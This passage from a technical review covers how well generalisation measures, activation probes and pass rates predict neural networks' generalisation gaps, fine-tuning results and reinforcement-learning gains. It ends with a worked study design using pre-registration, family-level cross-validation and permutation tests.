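Across all networks, the path norm looks no better than a measure that detects only depth, but it does clearly better when only one setting varies at a time. On this stricter test, a measure that detects only one of the seven settings can score at most 1/7, or about 0.14.

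The spectral bound comes from a theorem that guarantees a small gap when the bound is small. In these networks, though, a smaller bound went with a larger gap. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is too loose to usefully limit the gap in networks like these, so a measure needs testing even when a proof supports it.

Sharpness did best, with a score of 0.52. The version in the table measures the smallest change to the weights, relative to their size, that raises training error above 10 per cent. Its score is close to what the true gap scores with a little noise added, so there may not be much room for improvement on this test. But its correlation with the gap was 0.82 when only depth varied and just 0.15 when only dropout varied.

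The same control would be useful for language models, controlling for size or family instead of depth. If a statistic reflects only a model's size, it should lose most of its correlation with benchmark scores among models of the same size that differ only in their data or random seed.

In 2020, many of the same researchers organised a competition to find better measures, which Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) describe in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Each task was a collection of networks to rank by their generalisation gap. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), entrants could develop their measures on five tasks, and the organisers scored the measures on a test set of four other tasks that the entrants had never seen.

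The organisers have since published all the tasks. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) reports results that compare well with the winners'. The claim may be true, but anyone developing a measure now can check it against the former test tasks as often as they like, so new claims of this kind need new hidden tasks.

### Some scores are harder to predict than others

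A prediction can also fail because of how the benchmark turns a model's output into a score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem. The paper predicts scores from compute, the amount of calculation used in training, rather than from activations, but the problem is in the scores being predicted, so it could affect predictions from activations too.

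On a multiple-choice question, the score comes from the model's outputs in four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct choice.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the available choices.
4. Give 1 point if the correct choice has the highest probability, and 0 otherwise.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well the result of each step correlated with compute across the models of a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions at step 1. Step 2 doesn't affect rank correlations. The share fell to about 40 per cent at step 3 and fell further at step 4. They found the same general pattern in five model families and twelve benchmarks.

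Even a perfect prediction of the correct choice's probability isn't enough to predict the score on a multiple-choice question, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong choices. If a model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong choices 0.2, it scores 1. If it gives one wrong choice the remaining 0.6, it scores 0. Suppose that over three checkpoints the correct choice's probability rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.36 to 0.42, while the probability of the most likely wrong choice is 0.35, 0.35 and 0.45. The score is then 0, 1 and 0.

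They argue that this doesn't simply average out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong choice to another can change the score in ways that don't cancel. They also cite work that found clearer trends after averaging dozens of benchmarks, so a broad average may still be a better target than any single one. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did little to help, because the Brier score, which squares the errors in the probabilities, also depends on the wrong choices.

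To predict a checkpoint's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from its activations, a researcher could train a probe to predict the log-probability of every answer choice, then calculate the accuracy from those predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest doing the same with compute instead of activations, but they don't know whether this would work, because the probability of the wrong choices can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one.

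The log-probability of the correct answer can be a misleading measure of ability, although it would be easier to predict. In Billa's small transformers, the log-probability passed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50 per cent. At that midpoint, the models typically got 0 to 15 per cent of answers right, so even a probe that predicted the log-probability perfectly would have overstated their ability.

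## Can activations predict what a model will learn from further training?

Two checkpoints with the same score can score very differently after identical further training. If neither can do the new task yet, a developer can't tell from their answers which will learn more. She might be able to tell from their activations, because a model can represent the information a task requires before it can do the task.

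### Twenty-five models from five originals

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, made an early attempt to predict fine-tuning results for models such as RoBERTa, which people then usually fine-tuned separately for each task. In each of 25 models, they trained probes to detect seven properties of a sentence, such as its tense, at 12 layers, giving 84 probe accuracies per model. In five-fold cross-validation, a regression on only three of these accuracies predicted the model's score after fine-tuning with 42 to 81 per cent less error, depending on the task, than a regression on random numbers.

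Zhu and colleagues picked the three measures by trying all 95,284 combinations and keeping the one with the best cross-validated score, but they didn't search for the best random numbers. On 25 models, the best of 95,284 independent sets of three useless measures would have about 42 per cent less error than a typical set. The real combinations overlap, so the search probably helped less than that, and it can't explain an improvement of 81 per cent. The relationships between the models might explain it. Twenty of the 25 were damaged copies, made by training four of the five originals on scrambled text, so the training folds usually contained close relatives of the held-out model.

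### The same training, 278 times

Yang and Park studied a much larger sample of 278 small transformers, which shared a training recipe but no weights. The models' final pretraining losses all lay within a 5 per cent band, but after fine-tuning, their accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

Random variation between fine-tuning runs explains little of this range. Across 43 randomly chosen models, each fine-tuned ten times, differences between the pretrained models accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in accuracy. Pretraining loss doesn't explain the range either. When 266 of the models were fine-tuned from the checkpoint at which each first reached the same loss, accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. These accuracies had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the same models fine-tuned from their final checkpoints. So before pretraining ended,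 the models already differed in what they could learn from fine-tuning.

The seed determines both a model's starting weights and its data order. To separate the two effects, they combined the starting weights of each of ten models with the data orders of the other nine and pretrained all 90 combinations. A model's original accuracy predicted neither how well its starting weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). With only ten models, both correlations are very uncertain, but they don't suggest that some starting weights do better regardless of data order.

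### What a correlation of 0.32 is worth

Yang and Park compared ten measures with later accuracy, including a probe for the angle that was fitted before fine-tuning. With 278 models, the best of ten measures unrelated to accuracy would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.11, so selecting the probe from ten measures can't explain its correlation of 0.32.

The pretraining loss had a slightly stronger correlation, −0.41, which means that models with lower losses tended to do better. But a developer who wants the best models needs to know how many of them a measure would find. Fifteen of the 278 models reached an accuracy of 0.30 or more. Suppose she fine-tunes only the 27 models that a measure ranks highest, about a tenth of them. *Precision* is the share of those 27 that turn out to be good, and *recall* is the share of the 15 good models that are among them:

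| How she picks 27 models | Correlation with accuracy | Good models found | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0 | 1.5 on average | 5% | 10% |
| Lowest pretraining loss | −0.41 | 2 | 7% | 13% |
| Highest probe score | 0.32 | 7 | 26% | 47% |

The loss has the stronger correlation but is barely better than chance at finding good models. The correlation depends on all 278 models, and 216 of them had an accuracy of 0.205 or less, which Yang and Park count as no real generalisation. A measure can therefore get a fair correlation by separating the worst models from the merely poor ones. The probe's lead over the loss in precision is uncertain because it comes from only nine good models. Yang and Park's 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −4 to 41 percentage points.

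Eight of the 15 good models are outside the probe's top tenth, and about three quarters of the 27 models in that tenth are not good. The probe could still save a lot of work. If the developer can fine-tune only five models, drawing them at random from the top 27 gives her an 81 per cent chance of getting at least one good one, compared with 24 per cent if she draws from all 278. The same probe is nearly useless for ruling out that a particular model could learn something, because it misses more than half of the good models.

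A study of only ten models could have reached a very different conclusion. If the true correlation is 0.32, Fisher's approximation puts 95 per cent of the results from samples of that size between −0.39 and 0.79. One team might have reported an excellent predictor and another, using the same probe on the same kind of model, a negative correlation. Ten models drawn from these 278 would also have a 57 per cent chance of including none of the 15 good ones, in which case the team wouldn't have known that such models existed.

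### Fine-tuning that preserves the activations

The probe is better at predicting the results of a different kind of fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model with a poor internal map of the cities can still fit the training examples by changing the map. Half of the 278 models reached at least 0.89 accuracy on new questions about a single group of cities, but many of these failed on the mixed questions. Models whose weights changed more tended to generalise worse (correlation −0.40).

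Yang and Park therefore repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the activations after the fifth of the six layers:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{x}\lVert h_5(x) - h_5^{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_5(x)$ is the current activation vector for input $x$, $h_5^{\text{ref}}(x)$ comes from a recent copy of the model, $N$ is the number of inputs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They replaced the copy at regular intervals, so the activations could change only slowly. Under this penalty, many models could no longer learn even the single-group questions, where accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. The probe's correlation with accuracy on the mixed questions doubled to 0.64.

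The increase makes sense because the probe measures whether the existing activations already contain the answer, and the penalty forces the model to rely on them. But the correlation of 0.64 applies only to fine-tuning with this penalty. Someone retraining an open model for misuse can use whatever method works, and the correlation for ordinary fine-tuning is 0.32. Even a correlation of 0.64 would be hard to establish with ten models, because the same approximation gives a range from 0.02 to 0.91.

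### Changing the activations directly

A correlation can't show that differences in the activations cause the differences in learning, so Yang and Park also changed the activations and measured the effect. In one experiment, they used a learned matrix to turn each city's true coordinates into a vector, which they added to the city's activations at every layer after the first, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city still had its own fixed vector but one computed from the wrong location, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The improvement therefore came from the correct geometry, not from giving each city a distinct vector.

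This experiment shows that a correct map is enough for good generalisation. It doesn't show that the maps the models form by themselves explain why some learn better than others, because the models here read the supplied coordinates instead of building their own map. When Yang and Park removed the coordinates, accuracy fell to chance or below.

Copying activations between ordinary models tests the original question more directly. They continued pretraining a poor model with the same kind of penalty, but used a good model's activations as the reference and kept the penalty on during fine-tuning. This improved two poor models, but training them to imitate the good model's outputs didn't. Before any copying, the good model and the poor ones gave the same most likely next token 81 per cent of the time. Imitating outputs raised this to 83 or 84 per cent, so models can make mostly the same predictions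 and still differ greatly in what they can learn.

Copying a good model's activations also worked on models that had never been trained on a statement linking an American city to one elsewhere, raising their accuracy to 0.32. None of 30 ordinary fine-tuning runs on such models got above 0.20, and showing them the missing links after pretraining didn't help in any of 25 runs.

Yang and Park then copied each of 274 models into the same poor model. The poor model's accuracy after copying correlated at 0.70 with the copied model's own performance under penalised fine-tuning. In a smaller test with 29 of the models, the poor model's accuracy didn't rise with their accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.21). This helps explain why the probe only weakly predicts accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, which depends on both the starting activations and how much fine-tuning changes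 them.

These experiments also copy all 128 dimensions of the activations, so they can show that the activations matter but not which property of them matters. A predictor has to reduce the same activations to a single number, and Yang and Park found no function of them that reliably predicts how well a model will fine-tune. Their evidence that the activations play a causal role is therefore much stronger than their evidence that anyone can use them to make predictions.

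A repeat of the copying experiment used Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, each of which has ten public versions that differ only in their random seed. Each model was trained on invented facts about which city a person lives in and which country the city is in, then tested on whether it could combine the two to name the person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the 160M models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the 410M models. Copying activations from a strong model at layer 10 of 12 raised the worst 160M model's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, while penalising changes to its own activations raised it only to 0.26.

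In the larger, 24-layer models, copying at layers 20 and 22 beat this control in 22 of 24 combinations of model, layer and penalty strength, but copying at layer 16 made little difference. Yang and Park had moved to deeper layers and weaker penalties after a first attempt failed, so the measured effect may be somewhat too large. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, though, because they retested the chosen settings with several fine-tuning seeds and two recipient models. They didn't test whether a probe could predict which Pythia versions would learn best, and ten versions would have been too few to tell.

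### Which problems will a model improve on?

One can also try to predict which problems a single model will get better at solving. Developers often choose training problems that they expect the model to learn from, for example by discarding those it never solves. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tested how predictable these improvements are, using eight further-trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, both small open models. Various groups had trained nearly all of these versions by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

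The outcome is the *gain*, a problem's pass rate after training minus its pass rate before. Duan looked at competition problems that the original model solved at least once but in less than a tenth of its attempts. Duan then removed problems on which the Qwen model often failed to finish its answer, which left 156 problems for the DeepSeek model and 249 for the Qwen model.

If a predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the gains, it may be weak, or it may be capturing nearly everything that isn't chance. To find out which, Duan estimates a *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach. Suppose the average gain on problem $p$ is $\bar{y}_p = s_p + e_p$, where $s_p$ is a component that all training runs share and $e_p$ is whatever is left over from the particular runs in the sample. The reliability $R$ is the share of the variance of $\bar{y}$ that comes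 from $s$. If a predictor $x$ is unrelated to $e$, then

$$\text{corr}(x, \bar{y}) = \text{corr}(x, s)\,\sqrt{R} \;\le\; \sqrt{R}$$

Nobody can observe $s$, but the agreement between runs gives an estimate of $R$. Duan splits the runs into two halves, averages the gains within each half and correlates the two averages across problems. If $r$ is the mean of this correlation over all possible splits, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average over all the runs:

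$$R = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

For example, if halves of four runs have a correlation of 0.80, then $R = 1.6/1.8 = 0.89$ and the noise ceiling is $\sqrt{0.89} = 0.94$. A predictor with correlation $\rho$ explains a share $\rho^2/R$ of the explainable variance.

The runs agreed closely. For runs that didn't share a lineage, the ceiling was 0.89 for the DeepSeek model and 0.90 for the Qwen model. Both figures are somewhat too high because every run's gain subtracts the same estimate of the original pass rate. If the original model scored low on a problem by chance, all the runs appear to gain on it. When Duan used separate samples of the original model's answers for the two halves, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84.

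Duan then correlated the average gains with several measures that are available before training. Some of them use the probability that the original model gives to a correct solution written by a larger model:

| Measure before training | DeepSeek model | Qwen model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average log-probability per token of a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Log-probability of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
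| Log-probability of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| A larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All measures combined by ridge regression | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling on the same problems | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The best predictor captures $0.52^2/0.95^2 = 0.30$ of the explainable variance for the DeepSeek model and 0.24 for the Qwen model. The measures that developers commonly use therefore leave most of the predictable variation in the gains unexplained.

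All of these measures are pass rates, likelihoods or solution lengths, and Duan's main comparison includes no probe on activations. A probe seems worth trying, because the missing information appears to depend on the model rather than the problem. On problems that both original models sometimes solved, the two models' gains had a correlation of only 0.25, although runs of the same model agreed well. For the DeepSeek model, a predictor based on features of the problem, such as its topic and number of solution steps, captured only 2 per cent of the explainable variance. But with so few problems, a linear probe could easily overfit.

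By the same formula, the correlation for Yang and Park's probe can be at most $\sqrt{0.74} = 0.86$, because the pretrained model accounts for 74 per cent of the variance in accuracy after a single fine-tuning run. The actual correlation is 0.32, so the probe captures 14 per cent of the explainable variance ($0.32^2/0.74 = 0.14$). Noise in the outcome therefore isn't the main reason the correlation is weak.

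### Using an earlier run as the predictor

If independent runs improve on the same problems, an existing run should help predict a new one. Duan tested this by correlating each run's gains with those of a single run from another lineage. The average correlation was 0.52 for the DeepSeek model and 0.34 for the Qwen model, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier measures combined. For 17 of the 18 runs, the existing run predicted gains better than the best measure computed from the original model.

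Errors in the shared estimate of the original pass rate also favour this method. With separate estimates, the existing run's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 and 0.21 for the larger model's pass rate. The existing run was still the better predictor, but by a smaller margin. The method also doesn't help the first developer to train a new base model.

Even a perfect predictor of the shared component would have a correlation of only about 0.53 with the gains from a single new run for the DeepSeek model, and about 0.60 for the Qwen model. This is because, among runs of separate lineages, the shared component made up only 28 per cent of the variance in one run's gains for DeepSeek and 36 per cent for Qwen. The ceilings near 0.9 apply to the average over several runs, in which much of the variation specific to each run cancels out.

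### Final accuracy is easier to predict than gain

Many studies predict how good a model will be after training, which is easier than predicting how much it will improve. Final accuracy is the original accuracy plus the gain, so any measure of original ability predicts part of it. Suppose original accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across problems, and the gain has a standard deviation of 5 points and is unrelated to original accuracy. Original accuracy then has a correlation of $20/\sqrt{20^2 + 5^2} = 0.97$ with final accuracy, although it doesn't predict the gain at all.

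Duan's results show the same difference. The measures available before training captured 54 and 58 per cent of the explainable variance in final accuracy on the two models, about twice their share for gains. The difference was larger on problems that the DeepSeek model already solved more than half the time. On those problems, the original pass rate correlated at 0.90 with final accuracy but at −0.79 with the gain. The correlation with the gain is negative because problems with high pass rates have less room to improve. A problem that the model solves 95 per cent of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points.

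A researcher who claims to predict learning should report how well her measure correlates with the gain in score, or how much it improves on a prediction from the original score alone. Original scores don't confound Yang and Park's experiment because all their models started at chance on the new task.

### Pass rates before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a correct answer more likely only if the model sometimes produces one. For this reason, several studies use *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model gets $c$ of $n$ attempts at a problem right, the estimate for that problem is

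$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct answers in 256 attempts, pass@1 is 1.6 per cent but pass@64 is 69 per cent. Two models with the same pass@1 can also have very different prospects for further training. If one always solves the same half of the problems and the other solves every problem half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent, but only the second has correct answers to learn from on every problem.

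Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested pass@64 on models that had first learned to imitate worked solutions. They made many versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, two open models, then trained each version by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In one set of experiments, they varied how many solutions a model saw and how often it saw them. In another, they varied which solutions it saw, such as short or long ones. The table gives Spearman correlations between predicted and actual accuracy after reinforcement learning:

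| Model | What varied | Using pass@1 | Using pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | Amount and repetition | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral | Amount and repetition | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama | Choice of solutions | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral | Choice of solutions | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The loss on held-out solutions did about as well in the first set of experiments, with 0.94 for Llama and 0.90 for Mistral. This loss rises when a model has been trained on the same solutions too many times, even while its accuracy is still improving. Such models gained less from reinforcement learning.

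These correlations are with final accuracy, so they partly reflect differences that existed before reinforcement learning. But pass@64 probably contains some information about the gain, because it predicted final accuracy better than pass@1, which is the starting accuracy. A measure that ranks models well can still estimate their final accuracy poorly. When Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the Mistral versions in the first set and predicted the other half, pass@64 had an average R² of only 0.57, with a reported error of 0.32.

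The versions of each model started from the same weights, so the results are about choosing a training recipe for a given model. Kang and colleagues also trained versions of a third model, Qwen3-4B, but left it out of these correlations because its final accuracy hardly depended on the recipe.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, and the researchers suggest using the earlier score as a test, which takes little compute, of whether the training will work. But predicting a model's final level isn't enough to predict how much it will gain. On MATH, a model with 4 billion parameters started and finished higher than one with 1 billion, but didn't gain more. Adding 10 billion tokens of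 text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining did increase its gain.

Bansal and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on some early checkpoints succeeded with one random seed and failed with another. They report the runs that succeeded, which makes the outcome look more predictable than it is for a developer starting a single run.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes improve a model whose pass@k is zero. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested 18 checkpoints of three small models on five-digit strings. The models had to carry out sequences of two to four operations, using both moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Each checkpoint had 64 attempts at 150 held-out problems. Nine checkpoints never succeeded, and eight of these gained nothing from reinforcement learning. The ninth, a version of Gemma 3 1B, went from zero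 to an average pass@1 of 0.48.

Qu later found that this checkpoint had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 held-out attempts would all fail 64 per cent of the time. The lack of successes was therefore compatible with a small but usable success rate, which would take a much larger sample to detect reliably.

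Testing the component skills separately didn't reliably show which checkpoints would gain from further training. Three checkpoints, including this one, performed each operation almost perfectly on its own but never solved a held-out sequence, and the other two gained nothing. Three others could rarely perform the second operation on its own, yet they had solved a few whole sequences and gained between 0.17 and 0.39. A probe that found both skills in a model's activations would probably have made the same mistakes, because a model could have both skills without being able to combine them.

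None of these three studies compared pass rates with a probe on activations. A probe needs only one forward pass per prompt instead of 64 complete answers, so it could be useful even if somewhat less accurate.

### A short trial run

Developers can also start the training and extrapolate from the early results. In Yang and Park's experiment, accuracy on single-group questions after the first 4 per cent of fine-tuning roughly predicted how the models would later rank on mixed questions. This takes more compute than fitting a probe to a frozen model, but it measures how the model responds to training as well as what it represents at the start.

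*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's score after fine-tuning, partly from a short trial run. For each combination of dataset and training settings, the method fine-tunes the model for 100 steps and records ten measures, such as how fast the loss falls and how much the gradients vary. The paper calls this trial run a probe, but it involves no classifier on activations. A predictor based on decision trees then estimates the final score from these ten measures and 14 measures of the dataset, such as its size and the share of near-duplicates. On 370 held-out runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points.

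Whether an error of 1.47 points is good depends on how much the final scores vary. If their standard deviation were 10 points, the R² would be 0.98, but if it were 2 points, the R² would be only 0.46. To test predictions for new data, a researcher should also hold out all the runs on a dataset together. She could then add a probe's score to the 24 measures and check whether the error falls.

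## Which study design guards against overfitting?

A research team has 12 open models from four families, each with a small, a medium and a large version. It ran the same 1,000 prompts through all of them and computed the effective rank of each model's activations (roughly, how many dimensions they use). Models with a higher effective rank in their middle layers seem to score higher on a mathematics benchmark. The team believes that effective rank can predict a model's score before anyone runs the benchmark.

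The pattern may be real, but the team found it in the same 12 scores it would now use as evidence. The team needs a study design that limits the effect of choices made after seeing the data and ends with a test on models released after the team had the idea.

### The use, the outcome and the baselines

The team first writes down what the predictions are for, because this determines what cross-validation should leave out. It wants to screen models from unfamiliar developers, so it has to leave out a whole model family at a time.

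The design then fixes the outcome, which is accuracy on one version of one benchmark, with a given prompt format and number of sampled answers. It must also specify what counts as one model. In the study of frontier models' benchmark scores, Zhu predicted in advance that adjusting for release date would lower the leading factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks by at least 15 percentage points. The drop was 14.9 points when each reasoning setting of a model counted separately, and 24.1 points when each model counted once. Zhu kept the first count as the main one and reported that the prediction had failed. But the 95 per cent interval for the 14.9-point drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data couldn't show whether the true drop was above or below 15. Fixing a threshold in advance stops researchers from moving it later, but it doesn't make estimates from a small sample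 more precise.

Newer and larger models usually score higher, so effective rank also has to beat a baseline that uses only release timing and scale. On held-out data, Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work with an average R² of 0.46 from that baseline, and 0.77 from a model's average on the other benchmarks. A new predictor with an R² of 0.4 would be of little use on these benchmarks.

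The team therefore fits two regressions. One predicts the score from the logarithm of the model's size, and the other adds effective rank. It measures the improvement on held-out models as

$$R^2_{\text{gain}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i^{\,\text{size and rank}})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i^{\,\text{size}})^2}$$

This is positive only if effective rank improves the prediction beyond what model size alone provides. The team also plans to repeat the analysis on untrained copies of the models and to run the benchmark twice to estimate the noise ceiling.

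### Freezing the analysis

Next, the team writes a plan that covers every remaining decision and deposits it with the code in a public archive that records the date. Researchers call this pre-registration.

Researchers can plan which layer to use before looking at the outcomes. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, studied how six Gemma 2 models represent 171 emotions. An earlier study of another model had used a layer about two-thirds of the way through, so Hollowell registered a rule to multiply the number of layers by two-thirds and round the result. For the smallest model, which has 26 layers, the rule gave layer 17, and Hollowell registered layer 18 as a check. For most comparisons, the registered plan also stated the expected direction and the smallest difference that would count.

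A plan should also cover what to do if the data are uninformative. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) registered eight hypotheses about how models represent numbers. Some of them relied on a model's accuracy at telling which of two numbers was larger. If that accuracy was at least 99 per cent or at most 51 per cent, Cacioli would treat those hypotheses as untestable rather than refuted. The team could set a similar rule for a benchmark that nearly all the models solve.

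Hollowell labels each analysis as registered (fixed before any of the study's data existed), pre-stated (fixed later, but before the analysis ran) or unregistered. The team's analysis of its 12 models can't count as registered, because the team has already seen their scores. Most studies that use published benchmark results can't either, because readers can't check whether the researchers had already looked at the results.

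### Splitting by family and choosing inside the folds

The team has narrowed its search to six candidates (three layers, each with two ways of pooling the tokens). It uses nested cross-validation, leaving out each of the four model families in turn and choosing a candidate using only the other nine models. The inner loop also leaves out whole families, so each outer fold takes 3 × 6 = 18 inner fits and one refit, and the whole analysis takes 4 × 19 = 76 fits. The team then computes $R^2_{\text{gain}}$ from the pooled errors on all 12 models.

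Leaving out whole families also removes the choice of how to divide the data into folds, which can matter a lot in small samples. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) used five folds to predict depression in 38 students from smartphone data, and the AUROC varied by 0.19 across six random divisions. A researcher could try several divisions and report the best, but there is only one way to leave out each of four families in turn.

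### Shuffling the whole analysis

Suppose the analysis gives an $R^2_{\text{gain}}$ of 0.3. To find out how often chance alone would do as well, the team uses a permutation test:

1. Run the whole analysis on the real data and record the score.
2. Reassign the outcomes at random among the models.
3. Repeat every step that uses the outcomes, including the choice of layer, the fitting and the scoring. Carry nothing over from the real run.
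4. Do steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, and count the number of shuffled runs, $k$, that score at least as high as the real one.
5. Compute $p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)$.

People often take a shortcut in step 3 by choosing the best candidate on the real data and refitting only that one on the shuffled data. Alve tested this on simulated data from 40 people, with eight classifiers to choose from and no link between the measurements and the diagnosis. A test at the 5 per cent level should give a false positive in about 5 per cent of such datasets. The shortcut gave one in 6 of 25 datasets (24 per cent), compared with 1 of 25 (4 per cent) when every shuffled run repeated the search. These rates are rough because there were so few datasets. But repeating the search also raised the 95th percentile of the shuffled AUROCs from 0.667 to 0.719, so the shortcut compares the real score with a threshold that is about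 0.05 too low.

Another shortcut is to keep the fitted probe and shuffle only the held-out outcomes. This tests whether that particular probe does better than chance. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) recommends refitting after each shuffle, which tests whether any probe could learn something from the data.

Even the folds may depend on the outcomes, for example when a researcher balances positive and negative cases across them. Alve first kept the original folds when shuffling the labels of another depression dataset, and the average shuffled AUROC was 0.471. With new folds for each shuffle, it was between 0.49 and 0.50. The original folds did not balance the shuffled labels, which probably caused the same negative bias that affects leave-one-out. This bias would have made the real result look more significant than it was.

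Because the shuffled runs repeat the whole analysis, they also repeat its biases. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) points out that a bias present in every shuffled run doesn't invalidate the test. Even a training-set score would be valid in principle, but an unpenalised probe with more dimensions than samples would fit every shuffle perfectly, so the test would never detect an effect.

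A permutation test protects researchers from biases they don't know about. When Alve repeated the search among eight classifiers on the second depression dataset, the average shuffled AUROC rose from 0.502 to 0.564, although the search took place inside the training folds and shouldn't have raised it. Alve couldn't rule out pooling the outputs of different kinds of classifier as the cause. Comparing the real score with 0.5 would have missed this bias, but the permutation test accounted for it.

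The permutation test also helps when there are many measurements per person. In another of Alve's simulations without a real effect, a test that treated every recording as independent gave false positives in 70 to 80 per cent of the datasets. Resampling whole people still gave false positives in 10 to 17 per cent, because it didn't repeat the fitting. The permutation test gave them in 2.5 to 10 per cent.

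### When there are few possible shuffles

With four positive and four negative models, there are only $8!/(4!\,4!) = 70$ ways to assign the labels. Permutation tests count the real assignment as one of them (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), so p can't fall below 1/70, or 0.014. For a probe scored by accuracy, the limit is usually 2/70, or 0.029, because swapping all the positive and negative labels also reverses the probe's predictions, which leaves its accuracy unchanged.

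Drawing more shuffles doesn't lower this limit, because about 143 of every 10,000 random shuffles would reproduce the real labels. Some software omits the 1s from the formula in step 5, so it can report a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) finds that most published p-values from permutation tests are too low by about one divided by the number of shuffles.

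Related models reduce the number of valid shuffles further. If the eight models are four pairs of near-copies, and both members of a pair always have the same label, there are only six ways to label two pairs positive and two negative. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/6, so no result could be significant at the 5 per cent level.

*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) sets out rules for shuffling data that aren't independent, using studies of siblings and twins. A shuffle is valid only if it preserves the dependence between relatives. Two families can trade places if they have the same number of members, related to each other in the same way. Members of one family can trade places if their relationships are interchangeable. The researcher doesn't need to know how strong the dependence is. Multiplying the options at each level gives the number of valid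 shuffles.

In the team's study, a valid shuffle gives all three of one family's scores to another family, matching models by size. Each model's size moves with its score, so the size baseline makes the same errors in every shuffle. There are $4! = 24$ such arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. To reach the 5 per cent level, the real arrangement has to beat all 23 others. Swapping scores within a family isn't valid here, because it would pair a large model's score with a small model's activations, and size affects both. If the three models in each family had the same size and differed only in their random seed, their scores could be swapped too, giving $24 \times 6^4 = 31{,}104$ arrangements.

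The smallest p-value the team can get depends on which models it collects. If its 12 models came in families of five, three, two and two, only the two families of two could be swapped, and p could never be below 0.5. With four families of three, adding a fifth would raise the number of arrangements from 24 to 120 and lower the smallest possible p-value to 0.008. Winkler and colleagues warn that restricting the arrangements can make real effects harder to detect, so a high p-value from 24 arrangements is weak evidence that effective rank is useless.

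### What the permutation test can't do

A permutation test assumes that the outcomes are *exchangeable*, meaning that every valid arrangement of them would be equally likely if they had no real link to the activations. *DOMIC* (2026) proves that no test on a single dataset can certify this assumption, so the team has to justify it using what they know about the models. The assumption may fail if, for example, one model family is two years newer than the others, because its scores and activations may both differ for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

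As Alve notes, the test also can't correct for choices the researchers made while developing the analysis. They tried other statistics before settling on effective rank, and chose their three layers after seeing a plot. The shuffled runs repeat the search among six candidates but not these earlier choices.

A low p-value from shuffling also doesn't show that effective rank is linked to mathematical ability itself, because effective rank might instead reflect the training data a developer prefers.

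### One test on later models

Only new data can reveal overfitting from choices the team has already made. The team therefore reruns the inner loop on all 12 models, publishes the resulting formula and waits for new model families. Whenever a developer releases one, the team computes the effective rank and publishes its prediction before running the benchmark.

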